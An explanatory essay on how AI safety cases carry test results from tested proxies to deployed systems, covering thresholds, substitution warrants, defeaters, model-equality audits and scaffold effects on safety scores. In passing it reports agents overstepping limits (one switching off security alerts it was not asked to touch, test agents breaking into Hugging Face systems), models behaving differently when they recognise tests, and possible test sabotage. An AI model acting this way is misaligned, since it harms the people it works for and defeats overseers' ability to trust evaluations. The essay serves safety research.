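# How an AI safety case can show that the deployed system, and not a proxy, meets its safety threshold

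## What a safety case claims and how a test can miss the deployed system

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated context. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and since 2024 developers of the most capable AI models have started to adopt them. The developer usually prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. An independent party reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers, often a board of directors or a regulator. They treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

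Most of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and the tests rarely run on exactly the system the public will use. They run on an earlier version of the model, on easier tasks, or in a setting customers will never see. So the safety case must give a reason to think the results carry over to the deployed system, and that reason is often the weakest part of the case.

### Claim, argument, evidence and context

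In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts. The claim, which they call the objective, states what has to be true for the system to be safe enough. The evidence consists of test results, expert reports and other findings, along with an account of how they were produced. The argument explains why this evidence bears on the claim and why there is enough of it. The context, or scope, sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which protections are switched on.

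The claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome. A claim about the product, such as "the design meets the standard", or about the process, such as "we tested it with the best available methods", can be true even if the system is dangerous.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary AI model, and it is worth following because of how far it travels. The claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can observe a rate like that in a test. The sketch therefore gets there indirectly. It lists the capabilities that a model would need in order to cause such an event, draws a red line for each one, and offers test results as evidence that the model stays on the safe side of every line. This is an inability argument: the system is safe because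 it could not do the harm even if it tried. By the end, a claim about deaths per year rests on a set of test scores. (Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sound, even for near-term models.)

A threshold is the stated limit that a capability, failure rate or risk must not exceed. The one-in-ten-million figure is a risk threshold. The red lines are capability thresholds, the kind developers mostly use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must not deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on a capability threshold must still explain why a model below it is safe enough, because the threshold itself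 is a judgement.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened faith in these rules because they gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. Safety cases spread as the alternative, later to defence and aerospace and more recently to driverless cars.

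Safety cases spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That year, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests such models, made safety cases a research topic. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written them into their safety policies. In 2024, Anthropic also published three sketches of arguments for a hypothetical future model, and judged that none fully dealt with the possibility of a model sabotaging its own tests.

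How well safety cases work is not well settled, even in the older industries that have long used them. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence for or against their effectiveness. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics say they create false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and about as hard to review.

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions people made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are one step among many. They criticize writers on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, when the developer looks for problems in a finished model and argues from not having found any. The criticism is a little broad, since some of those writers briefly discuss development. But to the extent that it holds, the gap between test and use matters more for AI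 than for aircraft. If an engine test turns out to be unrepresentative, engineers still have the design records and the known physics of the materials. An AI developer whose test is unrepresentative may have little other evidence of safety.

### What the deployed system contains

The core of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The deployed system is the weights together with the configuration, safeguards, users and uses that exist after release. Nobody uses the weights alone, although model names make it easy to think of them as the system.

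Configuration means everything around the weights that affects behaviour:

- the system prompt, which is the standing text of instructions that the model receives before the user's own words;
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each next word;
- the numerical precision, or how many bits the computer spends on each number (fewer bits make the model cheaper to run and slightly change its calculations);
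- the scaffold, the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and passes results between calls;
- the tools themselves, such as a web browser, a command line or access to a database;
- the safeguards, which are measures inside or outside the model that block, detect or limit harmful behaviour.

Some of these belong to the developer and some to the customer. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model typically writes its own system prompt and connects its own tools, and the developer may never see either.

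Users and uses are harder to specify. The definition that Anthropic took from the AI Safety Institute covers safety "for a given application in a given environment". This suits a reactor, but a general-purpose model has no given application in that sense. Buhl and colleagues accept that the context will often be wide release, with many people using the system in open-ended ways. In their sketch, anyone with a free online account can reach the model, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The sketch also includes a margin for the improvement that a year of better prompting and scaffolds might bring. Once the system exceeds its margins, the developer has to write a new case.

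### Four ways a test can be a proxy

A proxy is whatever a developer tests or measures in place of the thing that the claim is about. Even careful developers rely on proxies, because a model might meet any of an endless number of situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post on how the company checks whether its models behave as intended, says that exhaustive testing is impossible, "so we rely on proxies". A test can be a proxy in four ways.

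1. It can use a different system. The developer tests an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), or the bare model without the tools that customers will connect.
2. It can set a different task. A multiple-choice quiz on virology takes the place of work in a laboratory.
3. It can run under different conditions. The system and the kind of task are right, but the model can recognise the setting as a test, or the mix of inputs is unlike what users send.
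4. It can measure a different quantity. The developer counts how often the model refuses dangerous requests, while the claim is about how much harm follows from the requests it answers.

One test can be a proxy in all four ways at once, and running more of the same test doesn't fix any of them. A developer who asks ten thousand quiz questions instead of one hundred gets a more precise score but learns nothing new about how that score relates to work in the laboratory.

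A test may make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, but models can also behave worse in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

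The models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, and OpenAI takes this as a sign that the test remains useful for comparing models. That seems right, but a safety case has to show that a model is below a fixed limit, and a model can be safer than the previous one and still exceed that limit. A test that can be off by 37 points is a poor way to check. Here the error made the models look worse than they were, which a cautious developer could accept, but it could go the other way for the next model or test.

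Better tests can narrow these gaps but not close them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that works alone for long periods, and saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. It paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

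### An invented coding agent

To see how each gap affects an argument, suppose a company sells a coding agent, which is a model in a scaffold that lets it read a customer's files, write programs and run commands. The company claims that the agent takes an unrequested destructive action in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions. A session is one job, from the customer's first instruction to the end of the agent's work. A destructive action deletes or overwrites data, or shuts down a running service, in a way the customer cannot easily undo.

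In the invented example, an action counts as requested only if the customer's instructions, sensibly understood, call for it. An action that results from misreading them is "unrequested". OpenAI describes a real agent that made this kind of mistake. Its user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too.

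Before release, the company runs 30,000 test sessions. A second model checks the record of each session for destructive actions that the customer's instructions did not call for, and it flags none.

| | What the company tested | What customers will run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A checkpoint from three weeks before the end of training | The final weights |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits per number | 8 bits per number, to save money |
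| System prompt | The company's default | The default plus each customer's own instructions |
| Scaffold | The company's own, with a limit of one hour per session | The company's own or another firm's; some sessions run overnight |
| Tools | A command line and a file editor, inside a sealed copy of a software project | The same tools, plus live databases, cloud accounts and the internet |
| Safeguards | None | A monitor that pauses the session before commands it rates as risky |
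| Tasks | 300 written tasks, each run 100 times | Whatever customers bring, in about a million sessions a month |
| What the company counts | Sessions that the second model flags | Sessions in which the agent really does take an unrequested destructive action |

This test is respectable by ordinary standards, but it is a proxy in all four ways. The agent under test has older weights and no monitor. It does short, tidy jobs, whereas some customers will leave the deployed agent alone overnight with messy old code. It works in sealed projects with no real people in them, which a capable model may well recognise as artificial. The company counts flags from a second model, which can overlook things, but the claim is about what the agent does.

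The differences also have opposing effects on safety. The monitor should make the deployed agent safer than the tested one, but the live databases give it far more to destroy. The table alone does not show which effect is larger. The company got no flags in 30,000 sessions with the tested system in the left-hand column, but its claim is about the deployed system in the right-hand column.

Until recently, a developer did not have to write a safety case. Then, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November,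 the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

Courts face a similar question about expert witnesses' methods. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to consider whether the expert applied a laboratory technique reliably to the facts of the case, even if the technique is sound in general.

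## The argument step from the tested system to the deployed one

A developer can only carry a test result over to the deployed system if the safety case says exactly what that system is. Most claims leave something out. A complete claim has this form:

> System S, in configuration C, used in context O over period T, keeps quantity Q below threshold t with confidence 1 − a.

The letter a stands for the chance of being wrong that the developer accepts, so a = 0.05 means 95% confidence. The company selling the hypothetical coding agent claimed that "at most 1 in 100,000 sessions" include a destructive action, which specifies Q and t but not the other terms. Each unspecified term lets the company present a weaker result as a stronger one.

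| Term | For the coding agent | What the company can do if the term is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System S | The final weights | Quote results from an earlier checkpoint |
| Configuration C | 8-bit precision, customers' own prompts and tools, the monitor switched on | Report whichever set-up scored best |
| Context O | The jobs that customers bring | Test on short, tidy jobs |
| Period T | The first six months after release | Go on citing the result after use has changed |
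| Quantity Q | The share of sessions with an unrequested destructive action | Count something easier, such as flags |
| Threshold t | 1 in 100,000 | Call any result low |
| Confidence 1 − a | 95% | Treat fifty clean sessions as proof |

Configuration can substantially change a model's behavior even when the weights stay the same. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results for a model that can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 0.19 for the single agent and 0.26 for the group, so a claim about the model's calibration needs to specify the mode. The system prompt matters too. In an automated audit, xAI found that the single agent cooperated with misuse in 18% of the scenarios that involved acting with tools, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it.

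The amount of harm a rate permits also depends on the period and context. With a million sessions a month, a rate of 1 in 100,000 allows ten destructive sessions a month. If use grows tenfold, the same rate allows a hundred. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem in their sketch by stating the limit per year for the whole deployment.

Researchers often leave out the confidence term. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule). Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Even a proper statistical interval accounts only for how results might vary between batches of test sessions. The confidence in the template has to cover the whole claim, including the chance that the developer ran the wrong test.

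### Where to set the threshold

A developer can set the threshold for a benchmark score, a capability, a failure rate or a risk. The choice determines which step of the argument is hardest.

| Threshold set on | Example | From the test to the threshold | From the threshold to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Running the benchmark settles it | The developer must explain why this score keeps people safe |
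| Capability | OpenAI's "High": the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | The test tasks must reveal the capability | The developer must explain why a model below the line is safe enough |
| Failure rate | A destructive action in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions | The test sessions must resemble real ones | The developer must know how much damage a failure does, and how many sessions there will be |
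| Risk | The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues: one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people | The developer must make every step from test scores to deaths | Only the choice of limit remains |

The gap between the test and the harm is the same in every row. A limit on a benchmark score is easy to check, but the developer still has to explain why that score is the right limit. This moves the gap from the evidence to the choice of threshold, where it is easier to overlook.

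In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) treat thresholds as measurable stand-ins for risk. They argue that a company should back each threshold with a model of how the risk arises. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company defines this, nobody outside it can tell whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

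### xAI's two release limits

xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model in a risk framework that it published in August. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and counts the contradictions.

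Anyone with the benchmarks can check these limits, but neither limit follows from the harm xAI wanted to prevent, which was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of answering each restricted request, independently each time, somebody who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If it instead always answers the same 5% of questions and never the others, the danger depends on which questions those are, and the score doesn't show that.

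Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, above the limit of 50%. xAI released the model anyway. It noted that the rate was higher than for its earlier model, Grok 4, but did not mention the limit. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was for coding agents and few people would use it as a general assistant.

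The MASK score may well be irrelevant to the coding product, because xAI ran the benchmark without the scaffold that the model was designed for, and the benchmark tests a different task. But a score of 30%, which xAI could have counted as a pass, would then have been just as irrelevant and shouldn't have counted in the product's favor.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the simpler objection that xAI wrote the limit without any exception for particular uses. It also says that xAI did not report whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit, and calls both limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. That seems a little harsh as a description of the 1-in-20 limit, since a model that answered half of the restricted questions would plainly be worse to release.

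xAI (2025) kept both limits in its December revision, along with a warning that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. By April 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified MASK, well inside the limit, but only as a single agent. xAI gave no figure for the multi-agent mode because MASK overrides the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions that each agent needs. Part of the product was therefore out of the threshold's reach.

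The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither number and does not name MASK. xAI (2026) now applies acceptance criteria without figures, adds "a margin of security", and makes an overall judgement that considers how reliable the tests were. It still runs a version of MASK, which has its own section in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Considering the tests' reliability is an improvement in principle, because a fixed limit on a benchmark ignores it, but outsiders can no longer check xAI's decisions against the two numbers.

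### The substitution step

Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the argument has to connect the system that was tested to the system the claim is about. Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova call this kind of step substitution. It is one of a small set of building blocks they proposed for Claims-Argument-Evidence, a method of writing safety cases as a tree of linked claims. A substitution step uses a claim about one object or property to support a claim about another, and it needs a side claim, or warrant, for why the exchange is legitimate.

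The company with the coding agent needs at least four substitution steps:

- from the older weights at 16 bits to the final weights at 8 bits;
- from sealed projects with two tools to live databases, cloud accounts and the internet;
- from 300 written tasks to the jobs that customers bring;
- from flags raised by a second model to destructive actions that really happen.

A company that writes "we tested the agent extensively" has taken all four steps without justifying any of them. If the company writes out the steps, a reviewer can ask for the justification for each one.

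### Four kinds of warrant

Developers can defend a substitution step in four main ways: equivalence, an upper bound, sampling and validated prediction. (The grouping is neither Bloomfield and Netkachova's nor a standard one in the field.)

With an equivalence warrant, the developer argues that the tested and deployed systems do not differ in any way that matters to the claim. The developer needs to list every difference and show, by measurement or with a good reason, that the effect of each is smaller than a margin set in advance. The typical defeater (a specific doubt that would invalidate the step if true) is a difference that nobody listed or that looked harmless.

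xAI could have tried to use an equivalence warrant to apply the single agent's 27% on MASK to the multi-agent mode. The two modes of Grok 4.20 scored within three percentage points of each other on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and seven points apart on calibration. A seven-point gap on MASK would still leave the multi-agent mode well under 50%, so it would probably pass. But this is a guess based on other measurements, and honesty may depend on the mode more than calibration does.

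An upper-bound warrant allows the tested system to differ from the deployed one, as long as the tested system is at least as dangerous. When xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1's knowledge of weapons, it removed the safeguards and gave the model tools, because it expected tools such as search to make the model more capable. Inability arguments rely on this kind of warrant because the test has to elicit the most a model can do.

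The developer has to show that the differences, taken together, cannot make the deployed system more dangerous than the tested one. The easiest way is to ensure that no single difference makes the deployed system more dangerous, since even one that does can undermine the argument. The coding company's test fails here because it left out the live databases as well as the monitor. xAI used a different kind of bound, arguing that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and so did not meaningfully change the risk. That argument depends on the strength of the evidence that Grok 4 was safe.

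A sampling warrant supports a claim about how often something happens. The developer argues that the test cases are a fair sample of real use, so the failure rate in the test estimates the rate in use. For this, the developer needs records of real use, a way to draw cases from them at random, and enough cases to bound the rate. One of xAI's sycophancy tests partly does this. It starts from real conversations, then adds an opinion for the model to agree or disagree with. The coding company's 300 tasks are not a sample of customers' jobs, because somebody wrote them for the test. The usual defeater is that use changes after the developer takes the sample. A sample can also miss rare situations, which may account for most of the danger when the limit is 1 in 100,000.

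A proxy test doesn't need to resemble real use if it has predicted real outcomes well enough before. A developer who makes this argument, called a validated-prediction warrant, supports it with forecasts they wrote down before earlier releases and then compared with what happened. One way to build such a record is to replay real conversations through an unreleased model.

The errors in the record also have to be consistent. In OpenAI's comparison between a safety test and real Codex sessions, the errors varied widely from model to model. If the error had been 20 points every time, OpenAI could have subtracted it. The typical defeater is that the new model differs from the models in the record, perhaps because it is the first that can recognise the test.

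An argument can use a different warrant at each step. The coding company might claim that the 16-bit and 8-bit versions are equivalent, sample real jobs through an early trial with a few customers, and have people check some of the sessions that the second model did not flag.

### Defeaters and the build-up of doubt

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. The case's writers attach each doubt to the step it threatens, then either answer it with evidence or record it as a remaining doubt. The aim is to examine the argument so thoroughly that no credible new information would change its conclusion.

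One defeater for the coding agent is "the agent can tell that the sealed projects are artificial". If this is true, the agent may still be safe, but 30,000 clean sessions in those projects are poor evidence about what it does elsewhere, and the company has to find better evidence or weaken its claim.

Some doubt always remains, and it adds up. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of its four substitution steps. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four steps hold is

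0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If the company does not know how the doubts are related, it can guarantee only

1 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.80,

because in the worst case the four doubts never overlap. The figure stays at 95% only if the steps all stand or fall together. To guarantee 95% overall, the company would need 98.75% at every step. These numbers describe the argument and not the agent, which may be perfectly safe even if a step fails. The company would simply have lost its reason for thinking so.

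When the threshold is a very small risk, doubt about the argument can matter more than the estimated risk. Suppose the limit is again one in ten million per year, and a developer is 80% sure of its argument that the risk is below the limit but thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The possibility that the argument is wrong alone contributes a risk of 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000, which is 2,000 times the limit. This developer should spend its time checking the argument, because a better test score would hardly change the total risk.

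In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found confidence difficult to quantify, although trying to do so helped improve the case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and using a panel of language models to estimate how likely each basic claim is to be true.

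A panel like that makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. A figure such as 95% for a single step is usually somebody's judgement. The arithmetic is still worth doing because it shows how quickly modest doubts build up.

### The York criticism and a reply

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that writers on frontier AI have borrowed the safety case without enough of the practice behind it. Those writers recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is no longer a reason to use safety cases for AI if developers leave out the techniques that engineers in those industries rely on.

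In established practice, engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, remove or reduce what they can, and name the person responsible for accepting the remaining risk. They keep doing this until the system goes out of service, and they record the work in the safety case. British regulators also require companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A capability threshold on its own gives a developer whose model is just below it no reason to reduce risk further.

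In one published framework for an AI safety case, Feakins and colleagues at York found that the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The framework left out whatever substitution steps lay between the tests and that claim, so nobody could challenge them. They fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", meaning documents that confirm a decision somebody has already made.

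Careful development does not remove the need for the substitution step, as an example from Feakins and colleagues helps to show. They consider how to reduce the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers cannot take all the relevant information out of the training data, so they train the model on human feedback. Feakins and colleagues call that method imperfect, and suggest further training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. These measures are sensible, but a developer can't calculate in advance how much each will reduce the risk, and has to test the model to find out. The argument therefore still depends on test results, and on whether they carry over to real use.

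The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI, and acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Buhl and colleagues note that in some settings a developer writes the safety case before building the system and updates it throughout the system's life.

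Development records would still make the coding company's case stronger. If the company can show that its 300 test tasks never appeared in the training data, it resolves the doubt that the agent was repeating solutions it had already seen. But it would also have to explain why success on those tasks predicts what the agent will do with a customer's live database.

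## Showing that the tested configuration is the one in use

A developer who argues that the tested and deployed systems are equivalent has to know exactly what ran in the test and what runs now. If the two are identical, that is enough to show equivalence. Usually they differ, and the developer has to measure how much the difference changes the system's behaviour.

### Tying a test result to a release

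| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Whether the server loaded that file, and how much it matters if the files differ |
| Checkpoint record | What training or conversion separates two sets of weights | Whether those steps changed the model's behaviour |
| Configuration manifest | Which prompt, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards the developer recorded | Whether the record is right, and what customers added |
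| Statistical comparison of outputs | Two services answer the same prompts differently | Whether services that pass also match on other prompts |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded particular software and weights | Whether the software is safe, and what happens outside the machine |

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, so a developer can record the hash of the weights before testing and compare it with the hash at release. The coding company's hashes would differ because it trained the model for another three weeks and then converted the weights to 8 bits. But they would differ just as completely if it had altered a single harmless digit, so a reviewer needs the checkpoint record to see what the company did between testing and release.

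The manifest should come from logs of what ran, because even careful researchers lose track of their settings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models in several configurations and found two such errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced 2,000 answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro, and Gringras had to discard them. A configuration error had also limited scaffolded models to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call instead of the planned 2,048.

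### Checking from the outside

Customers and regulators rarely see these records. They usually reach a model through an API, which takes requests from other programs and returns the model's answers. A company that hosts another developer's model can save money by lowering the model's numerical precision or swapping in a smaller model, and nobody outside the company would see the change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which each pair of answers has the same token. The test statistic is

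average match within the trusted copy's answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups.

Suppose two answers from the same source, either the API or the trusted copy, usually match in 12 of 50 positions, and two from different sources match in 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To see whether 4 could be luck, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the API and the trusted copy differ.

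In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, which is its chance of catching a real change such as lower precision. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed by more than a different model's answers would have.

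A developer who tests an earlier checkpoint can't assume that later training on one subject leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Gao and colleagues trained a model a little further on computer code and compared how it answered prompts from Wikipedia before and after. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

A positive result shows only that the outputs differ, and the altered model may be just as safe. A negative result is even weaker evidence, especially when the change is small. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the same test on smaller models and their lower-precision versions. It detected the difference less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is its false alarm rate when nothing has changed. They also trained text classifiers to tell original models from their 8-bit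 versions, but these did no better than chance. Asking a model about its own size or precision worked less than 5% of the time.

The coding company made the same kind of change, and the failed detections shouldn't reassure it much. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could double without visibly affecting a few hundred short answers.

According to Cai and colleagues, a dishonest provider could also send only some requests to the advertised model, or recognise an auditor's prompts and use that model only for those. An audit that uses a published benchmark is particularly easy to cheat.

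An auditor with a local copy of the model can better check whether the API serves the same model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues in which the auditor uses the copy to rank the API's answer to each prompt among the copy's own answers, typically a hundred. If the models are the same, the ranks across many prompts should be evenly spread. The auditor needs the probabilities that the local copy assigns to each token, so for a closed model only the developer, or an inspector with the developer's cooperation, can run this test.

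Hardware attestation checks the software itself rather than its outputs. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, which calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the tested version. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but the provider has to install suitable hardware and agree to use it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, can show that a computation used particular weights without revealing them, but they are still very slow for large models. For the coding agent, attestation could cover the weights, the default prompt and the monitor, but not a customer's live database.

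### Two mismatches in April 2025

A score can be attributed to the wrong system without any attack or hidden substitution. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the weights it released to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

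The same month, OpenAI released o3. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, had tested a preview under that name in December 2024, and the preview scored 75.7% within the standard limit on computing costs. The public version scored about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models.

How much such a mismatch matters depends on the claim. A developer who argued that o3 was incapable of something could have relied on tests of the stronger preview, since an upper-bound warrant allows the tested system to be more capable than the deployed one. But the preview's higher puzzle score doesn't justify using it to estimate how often o3 deceives users or deletes their files, because the preview may have done so more or less often than o3.

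### What a scaffold does to a safety score

Gringras's study is the most detailed measurement so far of how changing the scaffold affects safety scores when the weights stay the same. It used four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a set of model-written questions for sycophancy, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered largely the same questions in four configurations, producing 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

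| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers | Change from direct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question in one call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

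Map-reduce produced one additional unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. Much of this loss seems to come from how the scaffold handled the test, rather than from splitting up tasks in itself. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when the model split them up, it nearly always left the answer options out of the calls that worked on the parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

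In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The open-ended version raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered the score by 9.2 points. Gringras extracted the multiple-choice answers automatically but used another model to judge the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring and do not show that the models became safer. Still, a developer who changes the answer format can shift a score by more than most of the scaffolds did.

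The averages also hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The term "map-reduce" is also too imprecise for a manifest. In a small comparison using 50 BBQ questions and only DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's version lowered the score by 28 points. A version built with the popular LangChain software, which showed every worker the original question, lowered it by 4 points.

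All of these figures call for caution. The study measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal, which are proxies for the dangers that most safety cases address. It did not measure help with weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate deception. Its scaffolds were simpler than commercial ones. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The main result holds without Opus, though the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points. An independent team should still repeat the study with software built another way.

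### Showing that a difference is small

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two systems are the same, though many reports treat it as if it did. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the systems are the same, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. A small or noisy test will rarely produce such data, so a developer could pass by collecting too little evidence.

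Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and starts by assuming that the real difference is at least that large. Gringras set the margin at 2 percentage points before collecting the data. The usual method, known as two one-sided tests, tries to reject two possibilities:

- the scaffold lowers the score by 2 points or more;
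- the scaffold raises the score by 2 points or more.

The configurations are equivalent within the margin if the data rule out, at the 5% level, both a difference below −2 and a difference above +2. This is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval lying between −2 and +2. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both passed. Neither interval includes zero, so both scaffolds had a statistically significant effect, but one too small to matter by the study's standard.

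The study also contains an example of the opposite result. Gringras used factual questions about AI as a control in the format experiment, and the open-ended version scored 1.0 point lower. That is close to the −0.8 for the two scaffolds, but it came from only ten questions, and the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15. The difference was not significant, but this does not show that the formats are equivalent, because they could still differ by ten points in either direction.

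A scaffold that makes no meaningful difference on average can still change results for a particular model or benchmark. Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test. Under the multi-agent scaffold, GPT-5.2 lost 3.9 points overall and Llama 4 gained 3.8. On BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, the same scaffold cut average accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%.

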